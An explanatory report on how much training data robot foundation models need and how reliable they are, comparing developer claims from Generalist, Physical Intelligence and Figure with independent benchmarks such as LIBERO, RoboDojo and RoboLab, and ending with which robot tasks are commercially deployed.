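Wu and colleagues found a similar trend with teleoperated robots. They trained LingBot-VLA, a model from the Chinese company Robbyant, on datasets ranging from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested it on 25 tasks with three types of robot. The success rate kept rising with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. They call this a scaling law, but the trend doesn't show how much data a reliable robot would need. The full model completed only about 17% of trials across all 100 of their tasks.

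Generalist's results fit the same pattern but are weaker evidence about the effect of data. Its average success rate on selected tasks rose from 64% with its previous model to 99% with GEN-1. The company used more data and computing power, but it also changed the training methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs. Outsiders can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the half-million hours of data.

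Adding data from very different robots did not reliably improve performance. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on four increasingly large data mixtures, fine-tuned each version in the same way, and tested it on simulated kitchen tasks. Without robot pretraining, the model succeeded 45.1% of the time. Pretraining on selected parts of Open X-Embodiment raised that to 54.7%, but adding recordings from other real robots lowered it to 48.8%. Then adding simulated recordings and data from robots that record joint positions recovered only about one percentage point.

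Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot arm, with operators who didn't know which version they were running. Every pretrained version beat the one without pretraining, but adding simulated data made results worse on three of the four tasks. They attribute the worse results to interference between robots with different bodies and controls.

Limited training may have contributed to the damage. The schedule of 240,000 steps with 256 examples each covers about 61 million examples, only a third of the full mixture's 180 million frames. If every mixture had the same schedule, each new source left less training time for the useful Open X-Embodiment data.

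These findings are compatible with Xiaomi's and Robbyant's, because both companies benefited from adding similar recordings, whereas Wang and colleagues added recordings that were less and less alike. Xiaomi's 20,000 hours all came from one kind of hand-held device, and Robbyant's nine robots all had two arms. Wang and colleagues also found that pretraining helped most in the kitchen tests when they described each movement relative to the robot's hand at the start of the run, rather than relative to the room. Xiaomi uses the same convention.

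Better training methods can also substitute for some data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that VLAct, a model trained on public data with 16 graphics processors, scored higher than LingBot-VLA in simulation. This is evidence that a lack of recordings doesn't explain all of robotics' lag behind digital AI, though the result may not carry over to real robots.

### The 100,000-year gap

In *Science Robotics* in 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the shortage of robot training data at 100,000 years. One can get a figure of that size by converting the text used to train language models into reading time. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about 11,400 years to read them. In 100,000 years, the same person would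 read about 17.5 trillion tokens, a realistic amount of training text for later models.

At 24 hours a day, π0's 10,000 hours of data equal a little over one year, Xiaomi's 100,000 hours about 11 years, and Generalist's half-million hours about 57 years. Generalist would need about 1,750 times as much data to reach 100,000 years.

Robots probably don't need that much data. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects, and people learn to use their hands from far less. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours already equal the waking life of a 17-year-old. This comparison shows that reading time is a poor measure of how much experience physical skill requires. It doesn't show that Xiaomi has enough data, because a 17-year-old also has touch, a single body to learn with and, if Erdil is right, a better learning algorithm. Robot foundation models also get much of the knowledge they need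 about objects and language from the web.

Xiaomi's scaling test allows a more direct estimate, which is hardly more encouraging. If the failure rate kept falling by a fifth with each doubling of data, cutting it from 25% to 1% would take about 15 more doublings, or roughly 650 million hours (75,000 years) of data. This estimate extrapolates from four tasks to thousands of times more data than the test used and assumes that nothing else about the model improves, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

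Even 100,000 years of recordings could be collected. That is 876 million hours, which about 440,000 people wearing recording devices could produce in a year if each worked 2,000 hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $17.5 billion. It would be harder to get them to record enough different objects, places and mistakes, since another million hours of folding the same towels would add little.

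The size of the gap also depends on what the robot has to do. Xiaomi tested its models in rooms they had not been trained on, while Generalist adapted GEN-1 to one task at a time. A factory that needs a robot to fold one kind of box can collect an hour of recordings of that box, but a household robot would meet new objects every day.

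## What developers' own experiments show

Robots do much better at tasks they have practised than at unfamiliar ones, even by their developers' figures. Generalist's 99% success rate for GEN-1 comes from a few repetitive tasks. Ai and colleagues say π0.7's success rate often exceeds 90% on tasks from its training data but is 60% to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

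Reliability, speed and transfer can improve separately. For example, a robot can learn to fold a box in half the time without getting any better at folding shirts.

### Reliability on trained tasks

Generalist charts success rates on three jobs for GEN-1, its predecessor GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. The last column shows how many times in a row GEN-1 did each job without a person stepping in.

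| Job | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | over 100 |

The averages Generalist advertises for GEN-0 and GEN-1 match the averages for these three jobs, so the headline improvement seems to be based on very few tasks. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task tested, but doesn't name the ones where it fell short.

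Generalist also shows GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts and packing 1,800 blocks in a row without intervention. These runs could have included failures, because a robot can drop a block and carry on with the next one. At a 99% success rate per block, the chance of packing 1,800 blocks with no failures is about one in 70 million. Either GEN-1 is far more reliable with blocks than with boxes, or the run included failures that nobody had to fix.

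Ai and colleagues tested whether one general model could replace a separate model for each job. They compared π0.7 with π0.6 specialists that had each practised a single task. The two-armed robots folded laundry, built boxes and made espresso. An espresso counted only if the robot dispensed and tamped the grounds, locked the filter holder into the machine, brewed the coffee and put the cup on its saucer. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists without extra training for these tasks, but it had already learned from recordings of their practice. The result is therefore evidence that one model can hold many skills, but it doesn't show that π0.7 could have reached the same standard without learning from the specialists.

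π0.7 also made progress on taking out the rubbish. By April 2026, it could take the bin from under the sink, lift out the old bag and fit a new one. The scoring didn't require the robot to tie the old bag shut.

Companies usually choose the tasks for such tests, but Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) used tasks that an outsider, Benjie Holson, had proposed on his blog. He had set bronze, silver and gold challenges in five categories. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 on each task it attempted, using under nine hours of data for most. It claimed gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It claimed silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. Its robot could not complete two of the gold tasks within the rules, because its gripper was too wide for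 a shirt sleeve and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which was not allowed.

The average success rate was 52%, so a medal means only that the robot could do the task. The company judged its own attempts and did not report the number of trials. It also trained an ordinary vision-language network on the same tasks, without robot pretraining. That version never completed a task and made 9% of the possible progress, compared with 72% for the full model. This fits Erdil's view that the supply of movement recordings is an important bottleneck. Physical Intelligence also attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data.

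Physical Intelligence's 52% is compatible with Generalist's 99%. Physical Intelligence made little effort to maximise reliability, and Holson had picked the tasks because they were hard for robots, while Generalist reported the jobs on which GEN-1 did best.

Physical Intelligence has also published an account from a customer that uses its models to pack orders. The customer saw better reliability with each version from π0 to π0.6, but still employs a remote team to step in when robots need help.

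### Long chores

Small failure rates compound over the steps of a chore. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chore succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step chore therefore succeeds 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, 82% at 99% and 98% at 99.9%. So a seemingly small improvement per step, from 95% to 99%, can turn a robot that usually fails at the chore into one that usually succeeds.

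Being able to retry failed steps would raise these figures a lot. Suppose the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of finishing all 20 rises from 36% to 95%. That is better than a robot with 99% accuracy that never retries. But the robot can't retry some steps, such as when it has broken the glass or spilled the food. If half of all failures can't be retried, the chance of finishing is only 59%.

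Generalist says GEN-1 can recover from mistakes that were not in its training data. When the robot knocked a washer out of position while sorting car parts, it sometimes put the washer down and grasped it again. At other times it pushed the washer partly into its slot to get a better grip, or used its other hand.

Retries help less when the cause of the failure remains. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar drawer handles among its model's persistent problems, and a robot that can't work a handle will probably fail the second time too. The robot also sometimes chose the wrong next step, opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

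### How many trials a claim needs

A robot that has never failed in a test may still fail quite often. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. The approximation is good for large n but too high for small n. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

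If GEN-1 succeeded on all 86 T-shirts, its true failure rate on T-shirts could still be as high as 3.4%. The text of Generalist's announcement gives no trial counts for its 99% success rates. If one of those rates came from 99 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be almost 5%.

The limit also assumes that the company made only the run it reports. A robot with a true success rate of 97% has about a 5% chance of handling 100 items without a failure. If the company attempts ten such runs, it has a 39% chance of filming at least one without a failure.

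A single successful video is even weaker evidence. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it, in one four-minute take without human help. If this was the robot's only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5%. If Figure chose the best of several attempts, the rate could be lower.

High reliability is much easier to show on short jobs. At GEN-1's speed, folding 3,000 boxes takes about ten hours. The household tasks in the π0.5 tests often took two to five minutes, so 3,000 trials would take 100 to 250 hours, plus time to reset the objects between trials. The lack of 99.9% results for household chores is therefore partly due to limited testing. But the success rates companies report for unfamiliar tasks are so far below 99.9% that more testing would not close the gap.

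### Speed

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0 and π0, which both took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Generalist started timing when the robot touched the box to fold it and stopped when the fold was complete, so this time excludes fetching the cardboard and putting the finished box away. GEN-1 also packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, again 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

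Throughput, the number of successes per hour, is a more useful measure than speed alone because a fast robot may also fail more often. If we count only folding time, GEN-1 would successfully fold about 295 boxes an hour at its 99% success rate, while GEN-0 would fold about 86 at its 81% rate. Most of the improvement comes from speed, since the higher success rate alone would have raised GEN-0's throughput only to about 105. π0.7 also had higher throughput than Physical Intelligence's specialist models at folding boxes and at the harder kind of laundry.

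Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. The company credits the robot's own practice, a new way of running the model, and pretraining on recordings of people doing other tasks at full speed. Running the motors faster is not enough, because friction changes and camera images blur at higher speeds.

Generalist compares GEN-1's speed with that of other robots, not a person folding the same box. Its results are good evidence that robots are getting faster at particular jobs, but they don't measure how much slower robots still are than people.

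### New homes, robots and tasks

Black and colleagues trained and tested π0.5 using wheeled robots with two arms. About 400 hours of the training data came from such robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. The team tested π0.5 in three real homes and a set of mock rooms, none of which were in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and in the mock bedrooms they made a bed. The team usually ran ten trials per task.

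The scores give partial credit for progress on a task. With four dishes to move, a robot earned one point for each dish it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. A robot that always ignored one dish would score 75% without ever finishing the job. The team also excluded some trials it had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other problems. This probably raised the scores, since a customer would count a breakdown as a failure.

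π0.5 did significantly better than π0 in the mock rooms. The team also trained versions on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, while keeping the number of distinct examples the same, and performance generally improved with more locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. On these four tasks, then, an unfamiliar home was no longer a major handicap, and most of the remaining mistakes must have had other causes. This depended on the wider training data. Without it, even the version trained in the test homes did much worse.

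Three real homes are a very small sample, however many trials the team ran in each. Even if a robot worked perfectly in all three, it might still fail in up to 63% of homes.

Figure tested its robots in more places, and in September 2026 it reported that Helix 2.5 had scored 56% in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a version trained without its data on human behaviour. If these are success rates, the difference is too large to be luck, even with only one trial per home. It suggests that recordings of people can help robots in new places, although Helix 2.5 would still fail almost half the time. Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 residential units, to make such recordings on a large scale in its buildings. Figure also says that an earlier version of Helix learned from human video alone to find its way through cluttered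 rooms.

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry with large industrial arms when they had recordings of the task only on smaller, lighter ones. Using generated pictures of the next subgoal, it folded T-shirts with the industrial arms 80% of the time. It wasn't simply replaying the recorded movements, because it often grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, while people controlling the smaller robot had tilted the gripper.

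Ten experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with the industrial arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Each had three attempts and no practice. An attempt counted as a success only if all three folds were aligned to within five inches and the shirt got full marks for neatness. With 30 attempts, the operators' true success rate could be from about 63% to 90%, so the near-tie with π0.7 is much less precise than it looks. The reported figure also can't come from exactly 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. More importantly, the people π0.7 matched were using an awkward machine for the first time rather than folding shirts by hand.

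π0.7 had more trouble with new tasks. It could do some short ones when asked, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker, but it couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction. A person had to coach it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train a second model to choose the steps, and the robot did about as well without the coach. The method needs no new recordings of movements, so it could make new chores much less work to teach, though a person still has to recognize that the robot needs teaching.

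The developers also tested π0.7 on instructions that contradicted its training data. Its training recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the test was to do the reverse. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, which tended to repeat the behaviour they were trained on. In another test, π0.7 had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had learned, and it succeeded only with the generated pictures.

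It is unclear how new any of these tasks were to the robot. The human video and outside datasets used for training include similar kitchen appliances, and Ai and colleagues say the training set is too large and varied to settle which tasks are truly unseen. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether the robot is doing something new or recombining familiar skills. That is reasonable for a customer who only needs the task done, but the difference matters more for forecasting, because a robot that can only recombine skills will fail at a chore that needs a skill nobody recorded.

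### Chosen tasks, resets and missing failures

The companies chose the tasks in these experiments, except for Holson's challenges. They could pick tasks that suited their grippers and drop any that went badly in early attempts, so a success rate averaged over these tasks is a poor estimate of how the robot would do on a randomly chosen chore.

Staff also reset the scene between many trials. In the shirt-folding test, every attempt began with a shirt lying flat on the table. In a home, a robot that drops a shirt has to start again with it crumpled, so one failure can make the next task harder. Long runs like GEN-1's are more realistic in this respect, although supplying the robot with near-identical boxes or phones is also a kind of reset.

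Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so a reader can't tell whether a good result came from the only experiment a company ran or the best of twenty.

Comparisons between versions of a model are more trustworthy than individual success rates, because an easy task or a careful reset helps both versions. Generalist, Physical Intelligence and Figure all report large gains from broad training data. But staff who know which version they are testing may bias the comparison by setting up the scene more carefully for the one they expect to win, or by judging its borderline attempts more generously.

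Small tests can also get the ranking wrong. If one policy truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, the worse policy will tie or win about 22% of the time in ten trials of each. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 80 trials of each. Black and colleagues reduced the problem by running 40 trials per policy in their main comparisons, alternating between policies and testing the differences for statistical significance.

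The Toyota Research Institute's 2025 comparison of pretrained and single-task policies was the most carefully designed of these experiments. The institute ran far more trials than the companies report, tested the policies in random order, and kept the operators from knowing which one they were testing. Pretraining made the policies more successful and let them learn new tasks from less data. The results support the companies' claim that broad pretraining works, but not their success rates, which nobody can confirm without testing the same robots on tasks the companies didn't choose.

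## What independent benchmarks show

Physical Intelligence has released π0 and π0.5, so outside researchers can test both models on tasks the company didn't choose. The results vary widely. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) lists a 97.5% success rate for π0.5 on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.8% for π0.5 on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots.

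### Why robots are hard to benchmark

Even with equipment designed to reset objects faster, Chen and colleagues needed 3.4 hours to run one policy through 180 physical trials. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task and vary the scene very little. Their own 2,331 real trials covered only three tasks and three kinds of change (the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position). When they used a statistical model to choose each new trial, they typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100.

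Hardware and rooms also differ between laboratories. Chen and colleagues fix the arms, cameras and lamps in a standard frame, and staff line up the objects with a reference picture laid over the live camera image. When the team repeated the full test three times for three policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, though results for single tasks varied much more.

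Simulation avoids most of this expense. A roboticist who helped run a household-robot benchmark at Meta writes in the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that about 60 teams entered the simulated part. The organisers tested only three of them on a real robot.

### How much of a LIBERO score survives small changes

LIBERO places each object within a region only 2 to 5 centimetres wide, so a policy can do well by learning where the object usually is. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls the usual LIBERO tests misleading and proposes a version meant to expose memorisation.

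*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a gentler test that keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the camera position, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one version of the ABot-M0 model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03% across the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a LIBERO-Plus score of 84.6% for π0.5. Good models therefore keep most of their LIBERO score, but the size of the drop depends on what changes.

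The table gives success rates for four models. The figures for MCF-Proto come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and those for ΔWAM, a world action model, from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Starting state | 31.9% | 60.8% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Instruction wording | 79.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
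| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

Changes to camera position and starting state hurt performance the most, and changes to lighting and background hurt it the least. Liao and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier benchmarks. A likely reason is that moving the camera changes where a cup appears in the image, so a policy that has linked places in the image to arm movements will reach for the wrong spot. A new lamp changes the colours in the image but leaves the cup in the same part of it.

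ΔWAM's 96.2% suggests that developers can largely overcome sensitivity to the starting state, at least in simulation. Nobody in this group has done the same for camera movement, where the best rival that *ΔWAM* cites reaches only about 76%. ΔWAM also drops to 58.4% when the objects are rearranged. Averages can hide such weaknesses. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* scores about 70% overall but 9.8% when the camera moves. Factories can avoid the camera problem by fixing their cameras in place, but robots in homes will have to handle objects that get moved around.

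Training on changes similar to those in the test also raises the score. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports 73.1% for a model trained only on LIBERO and 82.7% for one whose training included LIBERO-Plus data. Its developers tested each model every 10,000 training steps and reported the best result, which makes both figures somewhat too high.

### Grasping well and grasping the right object

Emukpere and colleagues designed a simpler test to find out what goes wrong when objects move. A simulated arm had to pick up the object named in the instruction from among an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube. They trained SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, at four levels of difficulty and ran 100 trials at each.

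SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time when each object stayed within its own patch of 4 by 6 centimetres, much as in LIBERO. The success rate was 37% with patches of 8 by 12 centimetres and 41% with patches of 12 by 16 centimetres. It fell to 2% when the objects could be anywhere on the table, although the team used more demonstrations for the harder levels.

The team concludes that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to pick the right object. The results with random placement support only part of this. SmolVLA grasped some object in 98% of trials at the easiest level but in only 12% at the hardest, so its grasping got much worse too. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, it succeeded only 15% of the time. Still, when it did grasp something, it picked the correct object in only 2 of 12 grasps, about what random choice among five would produce.

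A second experiment separates the two skills better. During training, each object appeared in three of five regions. The team tested it in the other two, where SmolVLA had seen other objects but never that one. Success fell from 44% to zero, although the arm still picked up some object in 31% of trials. It ended near the named object in only 2% of trials, compared with 100% when the object was in a region where it had appeared during training. SmolVLA had apparently learned to associate the word "mug" with the places where mugs had appeared, not with the mugs themselves.

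More data of the same kind hardly helped. With objects placed at random, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA at 1% to 2% and raised π0.5 from 4% to 6%. The π0.5 result may understate what the model can do, because the team trained only the action expert and left the vision network unchanged.

### Broader tests in simulation

RoboLab, which Nvidia runs, has 120 simulated tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere. Its leaderboard reports results in three columns. The visual column covers tasks that depend on colour, size or the kind of object. The relational column covers counting, spatial relations and instructions that join several conditions. The procedural column covers stacking objects, turning them over and using them correctly.

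In November 2026, a system called AMP1 led with 86.0% overall, while π0 scored 5.0%. AMP1 scored between 81% and 89% on each of the three task types. π0 scored 6.4% on relational tasks, 1.9% on visual tasks and 0.5% on procedural ones.

Nvidia's leaderboard classes AMP1 and the runner-up (57.1%) as "agentic" language models rather than VLAs, which suggests that a language model plans the work and directs other software to move the arm. The best VLA scored 49.2%. On pick-and-place tasks, some of the skill of digital agents therefore seems to carry over to robots, at least simulated ones. The size of AMP1's lead may overstate its ability, because the benchmark's code is public and developers can practise on it. Nvidia also enters its own models, but they finish well below the top, so there is little sign that it favours them.

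RoboDojo's simulated tasks are much harder. All 42 use two arms, and they test precision, memory, and the ability to handle long sequences of steps, changed scenes and unfamiliar instructions. In one task, the robot has to push tubes into narrow holes. In another, it watches an object disappear on a conveyor belt and must later pick out a matching one. Chen and colleagues trained 30 policies on these tasks, and the best, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.8% in July 2026. Experts controlling the same simulated arms through virtual reality succeeded 76% of the time.

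No policy exceeded 15% in any of the five categories. The worst results came from unfamiliar instructions that called for familiar skills, where the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 1.7% of trials and the experts in 80%.

Policies also scored much lower when the scene changed. With partial credit, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 out of 100 in the standard scene, but only 1.6 when Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects. π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8. Because they made all these changes at once and added as many as 25 stray objects, their results don't contradict the mild effect of lighting alone in LIBERO-Plus. Many policies also failed to detect their own mistakes. After failing to line up a key with a lock, they often went on to make the motion for inserting it.

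### Tests on real robots

For RoboDojo's physical tasks, Chen and colleagues tested ten policies on three kinds of two-armed robot. Three people scored a recording of each trial without knowing which policy was running. π0.5 came first with 23 successes in 180 trials, the 12.8% quoted above. It stacked bowls successfully in six of ten trials, but none of the ten policies earned even partial credit for plugging in a charger.

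Expert operators completed every task with the same arms. This is strong evidence that the policies, rather than the motors or grippers, limit these robots. Hardware could still be the limit on other tasks, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that suited the arms.

Results on cheaper robots are less bleak. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test around a small arm called the SO-101, two cameras and a photographer's light box, for about $1,050 in total. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as folding a towel or opening a toy-sized oven, and gave it five attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded 54% of the time. Its success rate was 35% on variants of eight of the tasks, which had new colours, shapes or counts.

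Counting was especially hard. A policy that had learned to shake a pepper pot once or three times kept shaking when instructed to shake it twice. Across three tasks with new counts, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts.

To check whether others could reproduce the results, Huang and colleagues had a newcomer build a second set-up elsewhere. On five of the easier tasks, π0.5 scored 72% on the original and 68% on the copy. The similar scores are a good sign for the method, though each is based on only 25 attempts.

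*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) compared four policies on the same arm, using four tasks and 20 trials per task. π0.5 averaged a 56% success rate. It moved a pen from left to right in 95% of trials and packed several snacks into a box in 55%. When it had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the other blocks, it succeeded in 10% of trials, and none of the other three policies exceeded 5%.

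Choosing the wrong colour explains only part of this. Yu and Qiu recorded an unstable grasp in all 18 of π0.5's failures on the colour task, but a misreading of the scene's state in only five. π0.5 had the highest recovery rate of any policy, but it recovered from only 31% of its errors across the four tasks.

In RoboArena, volunteers in different laboratories run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and say which did better. Because each laboratory compares both policies on its own robot, differences between laboratories matter less. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams gamed RoboArena by leaving assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers now flag policies that have few comparisons. One flagged policy, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place. In RoboDojo's physical tests,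 a Spirit model succeeded once in 180 trials. A high rank in RoboArena doesn't guarantee competence elsewhere, though the two results may involve different versions of the model, and RoboArena uses a single arm and mostly simple pick-and-place tasks.

### Whether simulation predicts real performance

According to Nvidia, RoboLab's rankings of policies in simulation correlate strongly with RoboArena's rankings on real robots. That would make RoboLab useful for choosing between policies, but it wouldn't show that a policy with an 86% success rate in simulation has the same rate on a real robot, because RoboArena measures only which policy is better.

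In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), X Square Robot matched its simulated robots' cameras, motors and controls to the real ones and found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores. Higher simulated scores therefore tended to go with higher real ones, but the simulated scores could still be consistently too high. X Square Robot also develops robot policies and was assessing its own benchmark. Its best policy scored 53.9% in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

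RoboDojo's results are less encouraging. Ten policies appear in both its simulated and its physical rankings, and the correlation between their success rates is 0.63. Without π0.5, which did well in both, it is only 0.32. InternVLA-A1 scored 1.1% in simulation but came second on real robots with 7.2%. Chen and colleagues didn't design the two sets of tasks to match, and chance has a large effect on results when success rates are this low, so 0.63 probably understates how well a careful simulation can predict performance on real robots.

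Robot models don't always score higher in simulation than in the real world. π0.5 did better on RoboDojo's real tasks than on its simulated ones. LIBERO's high scores come more from its fixed layouts than from its use of simulation.

### How fast scores are rising

Several benchmarks scored both π0 (October 2024) and π0.5 (April 2025) under the same rules, which allows a comparison over time. The last column shows π0.5's odds of success (successes per failure) divided by π0's.

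| Test | π0 | π0.5 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 86.0% | 97.5% | 6 times |
| RoboLab | 5.0% | 28.0% | 7 times |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 1.5% | 6.9% | 5 times |
| RoboDojo, real | 1.7% | 12.8% | 9 times |
| VLA-REPLICA, familiar tasks | 34% | 54% | 2 times |
| VLA-REPLICA, changed tasks | 30% | 35% | 1.3 times |

This is a large improvement for six months, but it is a single improvement by one company, and it was much smaller on the cheap arm. The real-robot figures are also based on few successes. π0 succeeded in only three of RoboDojo's 180 trials.

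Later progress is harder to judge. In July 2026, π0.5 still led RoboDojo's physical ranking, 15 months after its release. In the blog post, the roboticist also notes that older robot models stay competitive longer than older language models, and suggests that π0.5's large store of robot data explains this. But the developers' newest models, such as GEN-1 and π0.7, are missing from these rankings, so π0.5 may still lead only because outsiders can't test anything better.

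Scores on RoboLab have risen much faster. π0.5 led the benchmark earlier in 2026 with 28.0%, until Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy reached 36.8%. By November, AMP1 had reached 86.0%. Much of the gain came from a different kind of system, since the best VLA score rose only from 28.0% to 49.2% over the same period. None of RoboLab's top five appears in RoboDojo's July rankings. Testing AMP1 on plugging in chargers or inserting tubes would show whether better planning also helps with precise contact.

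### How 99% and 9% can both be true

The amount of training data per task doesn't explain the gap between Generalist's 99% success rates and RoboDojo's best simulated result of 8.8%. RoboDojo's physical training set has 17.9 hours of demonstrations for 18 tasks, or about one hour per task, the same amount Generalist used.

Generalist benefited from pretraining, its robots' own practice, and working on a few repetitive jobs. Chen and colleagues chose tasks to expose weaknesses, and they counted an attempt as a failure even if the robot completed four steps out of five.

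RoboDojo may also underrate some policies, because Chen and colleagues had to train 30 of them and couldn't tune each as carefully as its developers would. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded in only 0.02% of RoboDojo's simulated trials. RoboDojo's greater difficulty could explain most of that gap, but a score so close to zero may also mean the training went badly.

Yu and Qiu's results with the pen and the coloured blocks show that success rates can differ widely between tasks, even with the same model, robot and number of demonstrations per task. A company that needed only the pen moved could truthfully advertise a 95% success rate, but a household that also wanted the blocks sorted would find the robot nearly useless for that task.

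## Where autonomous robots are in regular use

A robot that can do only one job may still be worth buying if a business needs that job done thousands of times a day. Most autonomous robots in regular use are of this kind, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would do on a benchmark with many different tasks.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, and excluded scripted and remotely controlled robots.

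| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, in controlled conditions and with reasonable reliability | Handling packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
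| Pilot deployment | Real work within a small area or a limited role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing items of varying fragility and weight; underwater inspection |

The grades depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Professional chefs already use a pair of robot arms called Zippy to cook meat, but cooking gets the lowest grade because the definition also requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

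All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, compared with only one of the other eleven.

### Why moving around is easier than handling objects

Mobile robots can tolerate position errors that would ruin a grasp. The margin is especially small for Vulcan, Amazon's robot for crowded warehouse shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vulcan's cameras underestimated the free space in a shelf compartment by 36 millimetres on average. A delivery robot could misjudge the width of a pavement by that much without consequence, but on a packed shelf that much space can determine whether a book fits.

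Robots that handle objects also have to control contact forces. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon, says that industrial robots have traditionally responded to unexpected contact either by making an emergency stop or by smashing through, often without detecting that they had hit anything. Vulcan has force sensors, but it succeeded in only 67% of attempts when it had to push other products aside first, compared with 91% when it put a product into free space. Some of this difference must come from the shelves being fuller when it has to push.

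Contact is also hard to simulate because nobody can easily predict how a bag of clothes will deform when a book presses against it. So Hudson and colleagues trained Vulcan's software on real attempts.

A robot that is moving around can also stop when it is unsure, usually without making things worse, while a robot that has dropped a glass can't undo the mistake. But stopping doesn't always solve the problem, as when delivery robots get stuck in the middle of the road. Companies still restrict delivery robots to small zones in a few cities.

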